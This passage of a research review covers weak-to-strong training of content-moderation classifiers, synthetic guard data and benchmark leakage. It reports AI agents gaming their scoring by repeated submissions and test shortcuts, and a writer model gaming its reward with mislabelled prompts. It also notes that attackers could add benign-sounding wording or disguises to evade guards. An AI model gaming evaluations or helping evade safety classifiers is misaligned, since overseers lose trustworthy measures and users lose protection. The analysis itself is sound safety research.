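Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, but this may hold only while the mistakes are hard to predict. When Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into every prompt, average performance gap recovered (PGR) on the classification tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A platform could accidentally recreate this problem if its stored posts still carry warning banners or removal notices that the small moderator triggered, so it should remove them before training.

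Burns and colleagues also measured the gain from stopping training when the student was most accurate against correct labels. In reward modelling, the gain was about 5 percentage points of PGR. On the classification tasks, it was 15 points over training to the end and 10 points over stopping based on weak labels. They call this "cheating" rather than a valid method because it uses labels that are assumed to be unavailable in this set-up. Choosing the stopping point on the test set also favours points where accuracy is high by chance.

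A platform that has paid for a few hundred correct labels can use them to decide when to stop training the student, as long as it tests the student on a different set. It should also check whether the student would improve more if it were trained on the first set instead.

### The confidence loss

The most successful remedy on the classification tasks gives the student's own opinion a share in the training target. Write f for the student's probability of harm, w for the teacher's, and h for the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1. The loss for each text is

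(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h),

where CE is the cross-entropy between the student's probability and the target. The weight α rises steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, which gives the student time to learn from the teacher what the task is. It then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This is equivalent to ordinary training on the blended label (1 − α)w + αh. The invented cases below use α = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5.

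| Text | Correct label | Teacher | Student | Student's verdict | Blended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm prompt in slang | Harmful | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gamer's "this level is killing me" | Acceptable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mild question that a children's homework helper bans | Harmful | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 |

In the first two cases, the student's better understanding corrects the teacher's errors. In the third, the teacher has learned an unusual policy correctly, and the loss trains the student to ignore that policy. The confidence loss cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the two models' predictions.

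With the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding an auxiliary confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the classification tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, and the advantage of using correct labels to decide when to stop training shrank from 15 percentage points to about 5.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, and most guard models are small by these standards. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B. It estimates that this pair falls in the range where OpenAI's results show little effect. The students beat their teachers on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Yao and colleagues saw a modest gain on harmlessness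 preferences with students from the GPT-2 family.

Rare harm causes a further problem. Burns and colleagues set the threshold for the student's verdict so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced datasets. If 2% of a platform's texts are harmful, a batch of 32 contains fewer than one harmful text on average, but the rule would mark 16 as harmful. When the classes are unequal, Burns and colleagues advise calculating the share of positives from the teacher's predictions. They report negative results with confidence losses on highly unbalanced data and when they left out the rebalancing.

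Rebalancing the dataset is difficult with only weak labels. If 1% of a million texts are harmful, a teacher with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 8,000 harmful texts and 9,900 acceptable ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. A training set made of all 17,900 flagged texts and an equal number of unflagged ones would look balanced, but only about 22% of it would be harmful. A confidence loss that still marks half of each batch as harmful would reinforce the teacher's false positives.

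Human reviewers could check the flagged texts, which is much less work than labelling the full million. Checking even a random sample of them would improve the estimate of how many texts the loss should treat as harmful. The operator would also need to choose the final threshold using ordinary traffic, because a student trained on a set with so many harmful texts will score everything too high.

The homework-helper problem would remain. One untested safeguard is to set α to zero in categories where the policy differs from most people's idea of harm, so that the student learns those categories only from the teacher's labels.

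### Intermediate sizes and trusted labels

Another remedy is to use models of intermediate size when the larger model is much bigger than the smaller one. A slightly larger model is trained on the small model's labels, then labels new examples for the next size up, and so on. In chess, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes and 50,000 new puzzles for each step. Performance gap recovered (PGR) improved, especially for the largest students.

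The method worked in chess because student models there learned well from teachers close to their own size and badly from much smaller ones. It produced small gains on the classification tasks, where a large size gap between teacher and student did little harm, and no gains in reward modelling.

A moderation chain would need each larger model to be better than the one before, which is not the case in many guard families. It would also need new harmful texts at every step. If 1% of texts are harmful, 50,000 new texts contain only about 500 harmful ones, spread over all categories. If a teacher applies an outdated rule, every later model in the chain would probably learn it too.

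A chain of models, each teaching a larger one, works better if each teacher passes on only its reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's label is correct, using the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. The network learns from a dataset with correct labels, then scores the teacher's labels on a different dataset of the same type. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels and can then teach a larger model. They report that gains built up along such chains and exceeded those from teaching the largest model directly.

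PGR leaves out the base score, and their results on general-knowledge questions show how much that can matter. The table gives average accuracies on five multiple-choice benchmarks for a 1B teacher and a 13B student, both from the OLMo 2 family, and the PGR calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 0 |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 0.81 |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 0.83 |
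| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 1 |

Training on randomly chosen weak labels gives a PGR of 0.83 but improves the student by less than one point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring "recovery" from the untrained student's score, which gives 12% for the random labels and 96% for the trusted ones, so their recovery figures cannot be compared with the PGRs in other studies.

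For moderation, the trust network would need correctly labelled texts from a related source. Publicly available safety benchmarks could supply these, but their labels follow their own policies, so the network might learn to trust labels that are wrong under the platform's rules. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the networks did worse when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

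Simpler filters have worked less well. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of labels in each class that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. EleutherAI trained a probe on the student's features to predict the weak labels, then dropped the 10% of examples where the probe's prediction differed most from the weak label. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than those trained on all of them.

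### Learning from the texts before the labels

Another method, generative fine-tuning, trains the student to predict the words of texts from the task before it sees any labels. This makes the features that matter for the task more prominent inside the model. Burns and colleagues did this with the conversations in their reward-modelling data, using both the preferred and the rejected replies without indicating which was which. They then trained the model on weak labels as before.

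This raised PGR by roughly 10–20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Combined with using correct labels to decide when to stop training, it brought PGR to 30–40%. Part of the gain may have come from the student learning from the quality of the replies, since people or stronger models had written some of them.

A platform has plenty of unlabelled posts for this step, but a random sample would contain little harmful text. The platform would have to add posts that the small model flagged and posts that users reported, and the user reports would help cover what the small model misses. Training on these posts could teach the student new slang, though it would not teach it which posts the policy bans. It also trains the model to produce harmful text, so the platform should not use that version in any product that writes replies.

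Another OpenAI experiment suggests a use for a small number of correct labels. On some of the classification tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy using the original student's features, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. The probe reached 78% when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the student on weak labels before fitting the probe to correct ones. The weak labels had improved the student's features more than its answers suggested. A moderation team could likewise fine-tune a model on weak labels, then train the final layer on correct labels under the current policy. That would give the team a chance to correct outdated rules, which is not possible with any of the label-free remedies.

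### Anthropic's automated search

The AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Their main task was reward modelling on the chat preference data. Two further tasks were to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that differed from it.

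The human researchers tried four existing methods on the chat task, including plain training on weak labels and training on only the confident ones, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy began with a different suggestion, and they shared findings and code.

The score of 0.97 probably overestimates what the method would achieve on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them pick lucky random seeds. On the other two tasks, they found shortcuts that bypassed the teacher.

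Transfer to other tasks is a better test. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

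The production-scale trial used Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, and data on how helpful replies were. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the posterior label model, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task.

#### The posterior label model

This method replaces each of the smaller model's labels with a new probability, based on the larger model's prediction and an estimate of how reliable the smaller model is on that kind of example. It uses no labels known to be correct.

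1. Ask the untrained student about each example in several ways. Three wordings and both orders of the two replies give six margins, each showing how strongly the student prefers one answer.
2. Describe the example by the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they agree with the weak label.
3. From these features, estimate how often the teacher would say yes if the true answer were yes, and how often if it were no. The method chooses the estimates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
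4. Combine the estimates with the student's opinion by Bayes' rule to get a new label.
5. Train the student on the new labels, use its improved predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and recalculate the labels. The agents' version does two rounds of this.

In moderation, suppose the student gives a slang prompt a 0.7 probability of being harmful. The teacher has not flagged the prompt, and the method estimates that it flags 40% of harmful prompts like this one and 5% of acceptable ones. The new label is

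(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.60.

The prompt is now labelled as probably harmful, despite the teacher's label. If the teacher were estimated to catch 90% of harmful prompts like this one, its failure to flag this prompt would be stronger evidence that the prompt is harmless, and the new label would be only 0.20.

The 40% estimate is a weakness because, without correct labels, the method has to infer the teacher's error rate largely from where its labels differ from the student's. If the student labels banned homework questions as harmless, the method may count the teacher's correct flags as mistakes. A platform could avoid this by measuring the teacher's error rate in each category on a correctly labelled sample and using those rates in the third step.

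The student's predictions also need to be informative and to reflect how rare harm is. With Claude Sonnet 4, the margins were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they asked for only a one-word choice and did not let the model reason first.

#### Selection by overlap density

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) introduces overlap density, the share of training texts that contain both an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. For example, some self-harm prompts contain both an explicit phrase (easy) and slang (hard). The teacher labels these prompts correctly because of the phrase, and the student can learn from them that the slang is also a sign of self-harm. The student can then recognise prompts that contain only the slang.

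Shin and colleagues look for overlap texts, which contain both an easy and a hard pattern. They first set aside the examples where the teacher has low confidence, which they assume contain only the hard pattern. From the rest, they pick the examples most similar to that group in the model's features. They tested this with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as the student. Students generally improved as the share of overlap texts rose, but could do worse than the teacher when there were too few.

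The first step may fail in content moderation. On a balanced task, a teacher that detects no familiar pattern should give a probability near 0.5, so low confidence marks the hard examples. But where harm is rare, a teacher that detects no warning sign will label the text acceptable with high confidence. Prompts written only in slang would then look like easy, acceptable texts.

The method that Wen and colleagues call "overlap density" scores examples differently, and it reached a PGR of 0.75 on the chat task. It favours examples with four properties:

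- A simple classifier can predict the weak label from the student's features.
- The examples nearest to it in those features have the same weak label.
- It has many close neighbours.
- The teacher is fairly confident but not certain, with a probability near 0.11 or 0.89.

The method combines the four scores, keeps the top half of the examples while balancing the two classes, and trains the student on those.

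The first two properties remove isolated mistakes, because an example whose label differs from its neighbours' gets a low score, but they do not remove systematic ones. If the teacher passes every slang prompt, those labels are easy to predict and match their neighbours, so the method may keep them all. The preference for close neighbours also disadvantages rare kinds of harm, which have few examples near them. A platform could select the top half within each policy category so that common categories do not crowd out rare ones. It would still have to search the texts the teacher passed for harmful ones, because a category made up only of the teacher's flags leaves out everything the teacher missed.

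## Training on texts that the smaller model writes or selects

Besides labelling existing texts, a smaller model can choose which texts a larger model trains on and write new ones. Many pipelines combine these three tasks, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped.

From labels, the larger model can learn where the platform separates acceptable posts from unacceptable ones, which it cannot learn from pretraining. Selection changes which texts the larger model trains on, which matters when 99% of posts are acceptable and easy to classify, but it adds no information about any single text. New texts can provide examples that the platform's records lack, such as a kind of scam that hardly appears in them.

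The larger model could fill those gaps too, and would probably write better texts, so the smaller model needs some other advantage. It may have trained on the platform's own posts and learned how users there write. It may also be more willing to write harmful text. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) found that safety-trained models such as Llama 3 were less effective at producing malicious prompts, and used Mixtral 8x7B for that reason.

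Many moderation models cannot write, because their last layer returns a score instead of words. To generate training texts, a platform would have to fine-tune a small language model on posts that its moderation model had flagged. The language model would therefore start without examples of the kinds of harmful posts that the moderation model misses.

Most research on weak models' texts trains the stronger model to produce similar texts. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a weak model writes solutions to maths problems. The stronger model first imitates the solutions that look correct, then learns from the probable mistakes by comparing better and worse answers. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy after it was trained to imitate weaker models' answers, and that passing the answers through GPT-3.5 Turbo first only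 partly prevented the loss. A safety classifier learns to label texts rather than write them, so a clumsy prompt can still be useful if its label is right.

### Small models as selectors

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, used a classifier of 300 million parameters to choose training texts for a 7B model. The team works at Apple. Their procedure has four steps:

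1. Train the small classifier on labelled prompts.
2. Calculate its loss on each prompt, which is high when the classifier confidently disagrees with the label.
3. Discard the 20% of prompts with the highest loss, as probable labelling errors.
4. Of the rest, keep those with a loss above the dataset's average.

This leaves prompts that are hard but probably learnable. In moderation, the third step could remove the most valuable prompts. If the small model gives a harmful slang prompt a 0.05 probability of harm, its loss on that prompt is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, compared with about 0.1 when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The high loss makes the slang prompt look mislabelled, although a larger model might understand it. A person could check a sample of these prompts before the platform discards them.

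After training on the selected prompts, the 7B model in this experiment wrote 10,000 new ones, which the team used to train the final classifier, the 300-million-parameter model, again. F1 rose by two to four points on three benchmarks but fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, rose on ToxicChat from 0.74 to 0.78, so part of the fall in F1 may be due to a badly placed threshold. The team did not compare the small model's selection with a random one, so the result does not show whether the small model chose well.

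### Why more accurate labels can train a worse student

*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) tested what makes weak data useful. The experiments used Qwen1.5 models and eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and common sense, but not moderation. The weak data were a smaller model's answers to existing questions.

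Zhou and colleagues used models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters as teachers, each training a student of the next size up. The students became more accurate than their teachers. The researchers then had each student answer the training questions, and trained a second student on those answers. The second student did worse than the first, even though the first student's answers were more accurate than the teacher's. Mixing the two sets of answers helped, but training on the teacher's answers alone still worked best.

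One proposed explanation is overconfidence. Training the larger model on its own answers reinforces what it has already learned, while the smaller model's answers to the same questions differ from the ones the larger model would give. The theory of patterned errors suggests a related explanation, that a student can exactly copy the mistakes of a model like itself but has trouble copying some of a smaller model's.

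If a platform used its newly trained student to relabel the training set and then trained another student on the new labels, the second student could be worse than the first, even though the labels would look better in an audit.

The accuracy of the teacher's answers does matter. Students did best when Zhou and colleagues used correct labels to remove all the teacher's wrong answers. To filter answers without correct labels, they trained a reward model the same size as the student. It learned to accept answers on which teacher and student agreed, and to reject the student's answers where they disagreed. They trained the student first on all the teacher's answers, then on those that remained after filtering with the reward model.

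With the 0.5B teacher, this raised PGR from about 30% to about 50%. It made little difference to a 7B student, but PGR stayed above 30% with larger pairs, up to a 32B teacher and a 72B student. In moderation, most posts on which the teacher and student agreed would be ordinary and harmless, so the reward model would see few harmful examples unless the platform balanced the agreed posts by category.

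When Zhou and colleagues replaced the weak data for mathematics with answers from an even smaller model, the student's other skills hardly changed. This result could help a platform whose small model is good at some policy categories and poor at others. If policy categories behave the same way, poor data on self-harm would not spoil what the student learns about fraud, but nobody in this work tested that.

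### How HaloGuard's matched prompts were made

Writing new prompts takes more steps than labelling them. The guard models in *HaloGuard 1.0* trained on about 1.26 million prompts, which Astroware built as follows.

1. Astroware wrote a policy in 46 parts and divided it into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists legitimate requests that a classifier might confuse with it.
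2. The generator received real prompts from public datasets as models of style. It copied their length, tone and vocabulary, so that the new prompts would resemble real traffic.
3. In a single call, the generator wrote a harmful prompt and a harmless twin on the same topic, using much of the same vocabulary. The harmless twin took one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics.
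4. Software and language models disguised some prompts with role-play, encodings or unusual formatting. They did this to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise would not give away the label.
5. Filters checked that each label fitted its text and that harmless prompts contained no usable instructions for causing harm. They also removed empty texts and refusals that the generator had written in place of a prompt. A judge model rewrote prompts that had drifted from the policy.
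6. Astroware removed duplicates and put everything derived from one concept, including twins and translations, into the same split. A test prompt therefore never had its twin in the training set.

The final corpus is 35% harmful prompts, 48% harmless prompts close to a policy boundary, and 17% ordinary harmless ones.

The model card for Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B* illustrates the idea with a pair of test prompts. One asks how to make chlorine gas at home to hurt people at the office, and the other asks, for a history class, what inspectors found about chlorine gas in Syria. If every prompt that mentions chlorine gas has such a twin, a rule that flags every mention of it is right only half the time. In the earlier arson example, where the teacher flagged every prompt containing "accelerant", the same kind of rule fitted all the labels.

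Because the harmless twins come from only nine angles, a student could still learn to treat a mention of a history class or a court case as a sign that a prompt is safe. Someone planning an attack could then add the same words to avoid being flagged. Step four adds role-play and other disguises, but this reduces the risk only for the disguises that Astroware thought to include.

HaloGuard does not show whether a small model could write such data. Astroware used Qwen 397B, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4.20 and Qwen Max for translation, and it does not name the model that wrote the English prompts. At least in the translation stage, very large models produced training data for classifiers with 0.8B and 4B parameters.

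Astroware also did not train a version without the pairs. The closest before-and-after comparison comes from an earlier guard, *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, which Astroware made by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard-4B on its own synthetic data and on jailbreaks from a red-teaming project. Average F1 rose from 0.8576 to 0.8654, and some of that gain could come from the jailbreaks.

It is also unclear what the larger HaloGuard model gained from the same training texts. In one set of figures in the technical report, the 4B model has a false-positive rate of 3.5% and a missed-harm rate of 9.6%, while in another the rates are 4.7% and 7.7%. The 0.8B model's rates are 4.3% and 9.5%, so the first set suggests that the larger model raises fewer false alarms, and the second suggests that it misses less harm.

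### What generated texts added in two experiments

GRAID measures what each stage of generation contributed. Rad and colleagues trained two classifiers, ModernBERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, each with fewer than 400 million parameters. They started with 600 real examples per class and added generated texts in two stages.

In the first, "geometric" stage, Llama 3.1 8B received a class name and a list of numbers summarising an existing prompt, and tried to write a prompt with a similar summary. The numbers do not contain enough detail to reproduce the original, so the new prompt was a variation on it. This stage added 600 examples per class.

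The second stage used Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters, to rewrite prompts in new styles. A checking model tested whether each rewrite kept its label and followed the instructions, and a separate measure filtered out rewrites too similar to the original. Failed rewrites went back to Mixtral with comments. Rad and colleagues added 1,200 of the successful rewrites to balance the classes. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on the same number of unfiltered rewrites.

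| Classifier and test set | F1, real examples only | After geometric stage | With checked rewrites | With raw rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The two stages together added 9 to 12 points of F1, but each stage also enlarged the training set. Rad and colleagues had drawn their 600 examples per class from larger datasets, so they could have trained on more real examples to measure how much of the gain came from having more data.

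The last two columns give a fairer comparison because their training sets are the same size. Checking the rewrites raised scores by one to five points. On BeaverTails, ModernBERT scored lower with unchecked rewrites added than when training stopped after the first stage, so extra generated text can reduce performance.

Ilin and colleagues varied how many prompts a version of Mixtral 8x7B wrote for the 300-million-parameter classifier, up to a million. On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 prompts raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.59, but with a million it fell to 0.55. On WildGuard, the first 100,000 lowered F1 from 0.83 to 0.78, and it reached 0.86 only with a million.

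Filtering the data again helped more than adding to it. Ilin and colleagues compared each synthetic prompt with real ones by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in a model's internal representation, and dropped those that scored below 0.60 against every real example. On ToxicChat, training on the filtered set gave an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the full million prompts. The real examples came from ToxicChat's validation data, so the filter made the training set more like that benchmark. A platform could do the same with its own traffic, provided it kept its test posts out of the examples used for filtering.

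Rad and colleagues rejected texts that were too close to an existing example, while Ilin and colleagues rejected texts that were too far from all existing examples. A pipeline may need both filters to remove near-copies and texts that no user would write.

### When the label comes before the text

Generation pipelines usually choose a label first and then ask the model to write a text that matches it. If the model writes something else, the text ends up with the wrong label. For example, a model asked for a harmful prompt may write one so vague that any reader would allow it, or it may refuse, and the pipeline then stores the refusal as harmful.

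Ilin and colleagues rewarded their 7B writer model for producing prompts that the classifier got wrong. The writer soon learned to earn the reward by writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text. After two rounds of such training, F1 on ToxicChat fell to 0.47.

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) measured the effect of checking labels for custom policies. Its four tasks concern repeated customer messages, the locations of employees, the format of an AI agent's plans, and health advice, so they are closer to policy compliance than to the usual categories of harm. For each example, GPT-5-mini received a label and one aspect of the policy, and wrote a borderline case. GPT-5-mini also played an "advocate", which argued for the label, and two judges. The pipeline kept the example only if both judges agreed with the label within two rounds. Otherwise the writer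 revised it or, after repeated failures, the pipeline dropped it.

On human-curated test examples, a classifier trained on the checked texts was 85% accurate, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked texts. When a single model criticised and revised its own work, accuracy was 53%, lower than with no checking.

A model can also write better training data than its own accuracy as a classifier would suggest. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 73% of human-curated examples of health advice, while GPT-4.1-nano, after training on GPT-5-mini's texts, correctly classified 89%. The two were within two percentage points of each other on the other three tasks, and OpenAI has not published the size of either model. One likely reason for the gap on health advice is that writing a text to fit a given label is easier than labelling someone else's text. For example, a small moderation model that fails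 to recognise veiled threats might still be able to write one on request.

This is probably the best argument for a small writer, but it doesn't settle who would check the labels. The small model is a poor candidate if self-criticism works as badly as it did here. The larger student could check them, but it might reject texts that contradict its own beliefs, which may be the ones it most needs to see. A large checker can also fail. In a test by Astroware, a model that checked Amharic translations of harmful prompts rejected 29 of 30 that other checks had found accurate.

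### Narrow coverage and uniform style

A model given the same request a thousand times tends to return variations on a few obvious answers. Mazza and Levi countered this by listing many specific aspects of each policy and asking for examples of each aspect. Accuracy rose as they added aspects, quickly at first and then more slowly.

A classifier can learn false patterns from gaps in its training data. An early version of the *HaloGuard 1.0* data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

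Astroware then translated both halves of each pair, which only partly solved the problem. In a later test, the 0.8B model wrongly flagged 69% of safe prompts in Indic languages, 63% in Southeast Asian languages and 22% in English. The 4B model, trained on the same texts, wrongly flagged 61%, 53% and 16% respectively, so a fivefold increase in size did not make up for the flaws in the Indic and Southeast Asian data. Astroware attributes the problem mainly to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 29% of its Indic data and 30% of its Southeast Asian data. Its own figures count against this explanation, because the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%) and for European languages (27%), where false alarms were much rarer.

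Generated prompts also tend to be longer and tidier than real ones. Astroware found that its generator overshot the requested length by about one size band, so it asked for shorter texts. In GRAID, the checked rewrites of BeaverTails prompts averaged 26 words per sentence, compared with 14 in the originals, and their reading level rose from about third grade to ninth. Rad and colleagues count this as added richness, but for a platform whose users write short, misspelled messages, it would make the training texts less like those the classifier has to judge. If one label has more generated text than the other, the classifier can also learn to use the style as a cue to the label.

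Using a smaller model to write the training texts could make these problems worse. Astroware reports that weak models sometimes got stuck repeating text when translating into languages with little training data, and more than 27% of one provider's output in Yoruba was repetition. Its filter drops a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40% of the words are distinct, or if any pair of adjacent words appears at least four times.

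### Small and large writers at equal cost

In the guard studies above, the models that wrote the training texts were all far larger than the classifiers they trained, where their sizes are public. Zhou and colleagues compared teachers of different sizes and found that larger ones produced better students. But every teacher answered the same number of questions, which favours larger teachers because a small model could answer many more for the same money.

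A fair comparison would give each model the same amount of compute. The compute needed to read or write a word is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a 1B model can write about eight prompts with the compute an 8B model needs for one. Suppose that 80% of the 8B model's prompts and 30% of the 1B model's are usable, and that there is enough compute for the 8B model to write 1,000 prompts. The last column adds an 8B judge that reads every prompt, which takes as much compute per prompt as writing one with the 8B model.

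| Writer | Usable prompts if checking is free | Usable prompts if the 8B judge's cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 800 | 400 |
| 1B | 2,400 | about 270 |

The small model loses its advantage because the judge has to read all of its unusable prompts too. In this hypothetical case, 45% of its prompts would have to be usable for it to match the larger model. Checking also takes a lot of compute in practice. In GRAID, the second stage, which includes repeated checks and rewrites, took about ten GPU-hours, compared with five for the first.

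The table also counts every usable prompt equally, which overstates the value of a model that writes repetitive prompts. A student model may learn less from eight rewordings of one threat than from a single threat of a kind it has not seen.

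## Ways that leakage can look like transfer

A student can score higher than its teacher without having learned anything useful from it. Leakage is any route by which test answers, or cues that stand in for them, reach the student and inflate its score. Leakage is easy to miss. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) describes a high-profile study that claimed to predict suicidal thoughts in young people. Information from the test data had influenced which inputs the model used, and the model lost its predictive power once this was corrected. The study, since retracted, received 254 citations.

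In weak-to-strong training, the damage depends on which of the four scores a leak raises.

| Route | Scores it tends to raise |
|---|---|
| Test items in the student's training data, with correct labels | Student |
| Teacher trained on the benchmark's own training split | Teacher, student and ceiling, but not base |
| Source or style that gives away the label | Teacher, student and ceiling |
| Benchmark texts in the larger model's pretraining data | Base, student and ceiling |
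| Test labels that the teacher assigned | Teacher, and any student that copies it |
| Repeated selection on test scores | Student |
| Traits hidden in the teacher's texts | Student, if the trait helps on the test |

### Test items in the training data

On a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 prompts, the teacher scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that is no better than its teacher, but has memorised 200 of the test prompts with their correct labels, gets all of those right and 80% of the other 800. It scores 84%, which gives a PGR of 0.4 without any transfer.

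Leakage can look like transfer when the student has seen correct labels for test prompts. A developer might use a few hundred correct labels to fit the student's final layer, or start from a larger model that another company has already trained on public safety datasets. Weak labels alone would not cause this, because a student that memorises the teacher's labels for test prompts also memorises the teacher's mistakes.

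In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured an extreme case of leakage on general benchmarks. They trained phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the benchmarks' test questions and answers. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 43% to 75%. LLaMA-65B, which is fifty times larger, scored 64.5% without this training.

Paraphrases are harder to detect than exact copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports that a search for exact duplicates can miss paraphrases, online discussions and synthetic data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded copies of some test items also raised scores on the benchmark's other items, but not on related benchmarks. Deleting the copied items from the test therefore does not fully remove the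 advantage. The risk of leakage is especially high in moderation when a small model writes training texts by rewording public jailbreaks, since one of the reworded texts may be very close to a test prompt.

A large drop in score on newly written prompts is a warning sign of leakage. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports a 57.2% drop on new prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause, although new prompts can also be harder. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on one it had not seen. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but protectai-v2 is built to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to hijack an AI system, and the unseen benchmark tests for harmful requests. It could have failed on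 that benchmark without having memorised anything.

Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe a practical set of checks in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They computed a hash of each prompt, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and deleted the training copy of any prompt that was also in the test data. An optional second check uses MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share. They also inspected any group of datasets that lost more than 1% of its prompts, instead of accepting the deletions automatically.

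Neither check reliably finds a thorough paraphrase or a translation. To find those, a developer can use a model's internal representations to compare texts by meaning, then have someone read the closest pairs. The developer can also keep all versions of a prompt in the same split, as Astroware did with its matched pairs. The safest test set consists of prompts that people write after the training data is final.

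Training on test texts without their labels is sometimes legitimate. Apicella and colleagues point out that some tasks involve a fixed set of items known in advance. For example, a platform that wants to clear a backlog of 50,000 reported posts can train the student on those posts, without labels, before using it to classify them. The student's score would then measure its performance on the backlog and might overestimate its performance on next month's posts.

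### A teacher trained on the benchmark's own training split

Many benchmarks come with a training split that the same people labelled under the same rules as the test split. A teacher trained on it learns the labellers' habits along with the task. If the labellers counted all swearing as harmful, the teacher will flag swearing, and so will its student. A base model given only a general policy will not, so it will lose points on every such item.

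This most affects the comparison between the student and the base model. In the standard design from Burns and colleagues, the teacher, student and ceiling all learn from data labelled in the same way, so comparisons among the three are fairer. The student has learned something from its teacher, but what it learned would not be useful to a platform that allows swearing.

The effect can be large enough for a small model to outscore a much larger one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues trained phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the training splits of all their benchmarks, leaving out the test questions. Its score on RACE-M, a reading test, rose from 41.7% to 54.4%, above LLaMA-65B's 53.0%. Such gains don't always extend to other tasks. GPT-Neo, a model of the same size as phi-1.5, rose from 24.0% to 35.8% on MMLU after training on MMLU's practice questions, but fell from 62.6% to 57.9% on the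 yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the same problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The classifiers were mostly linear probes on the activations of larger language models, and they learned from the datasets' own labels instead of a teacher's. For the six datasets with official test splits, accuracy on those splits was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points higher when the classifier had trained on the same dataset than when Fomin left that dataset out of training.

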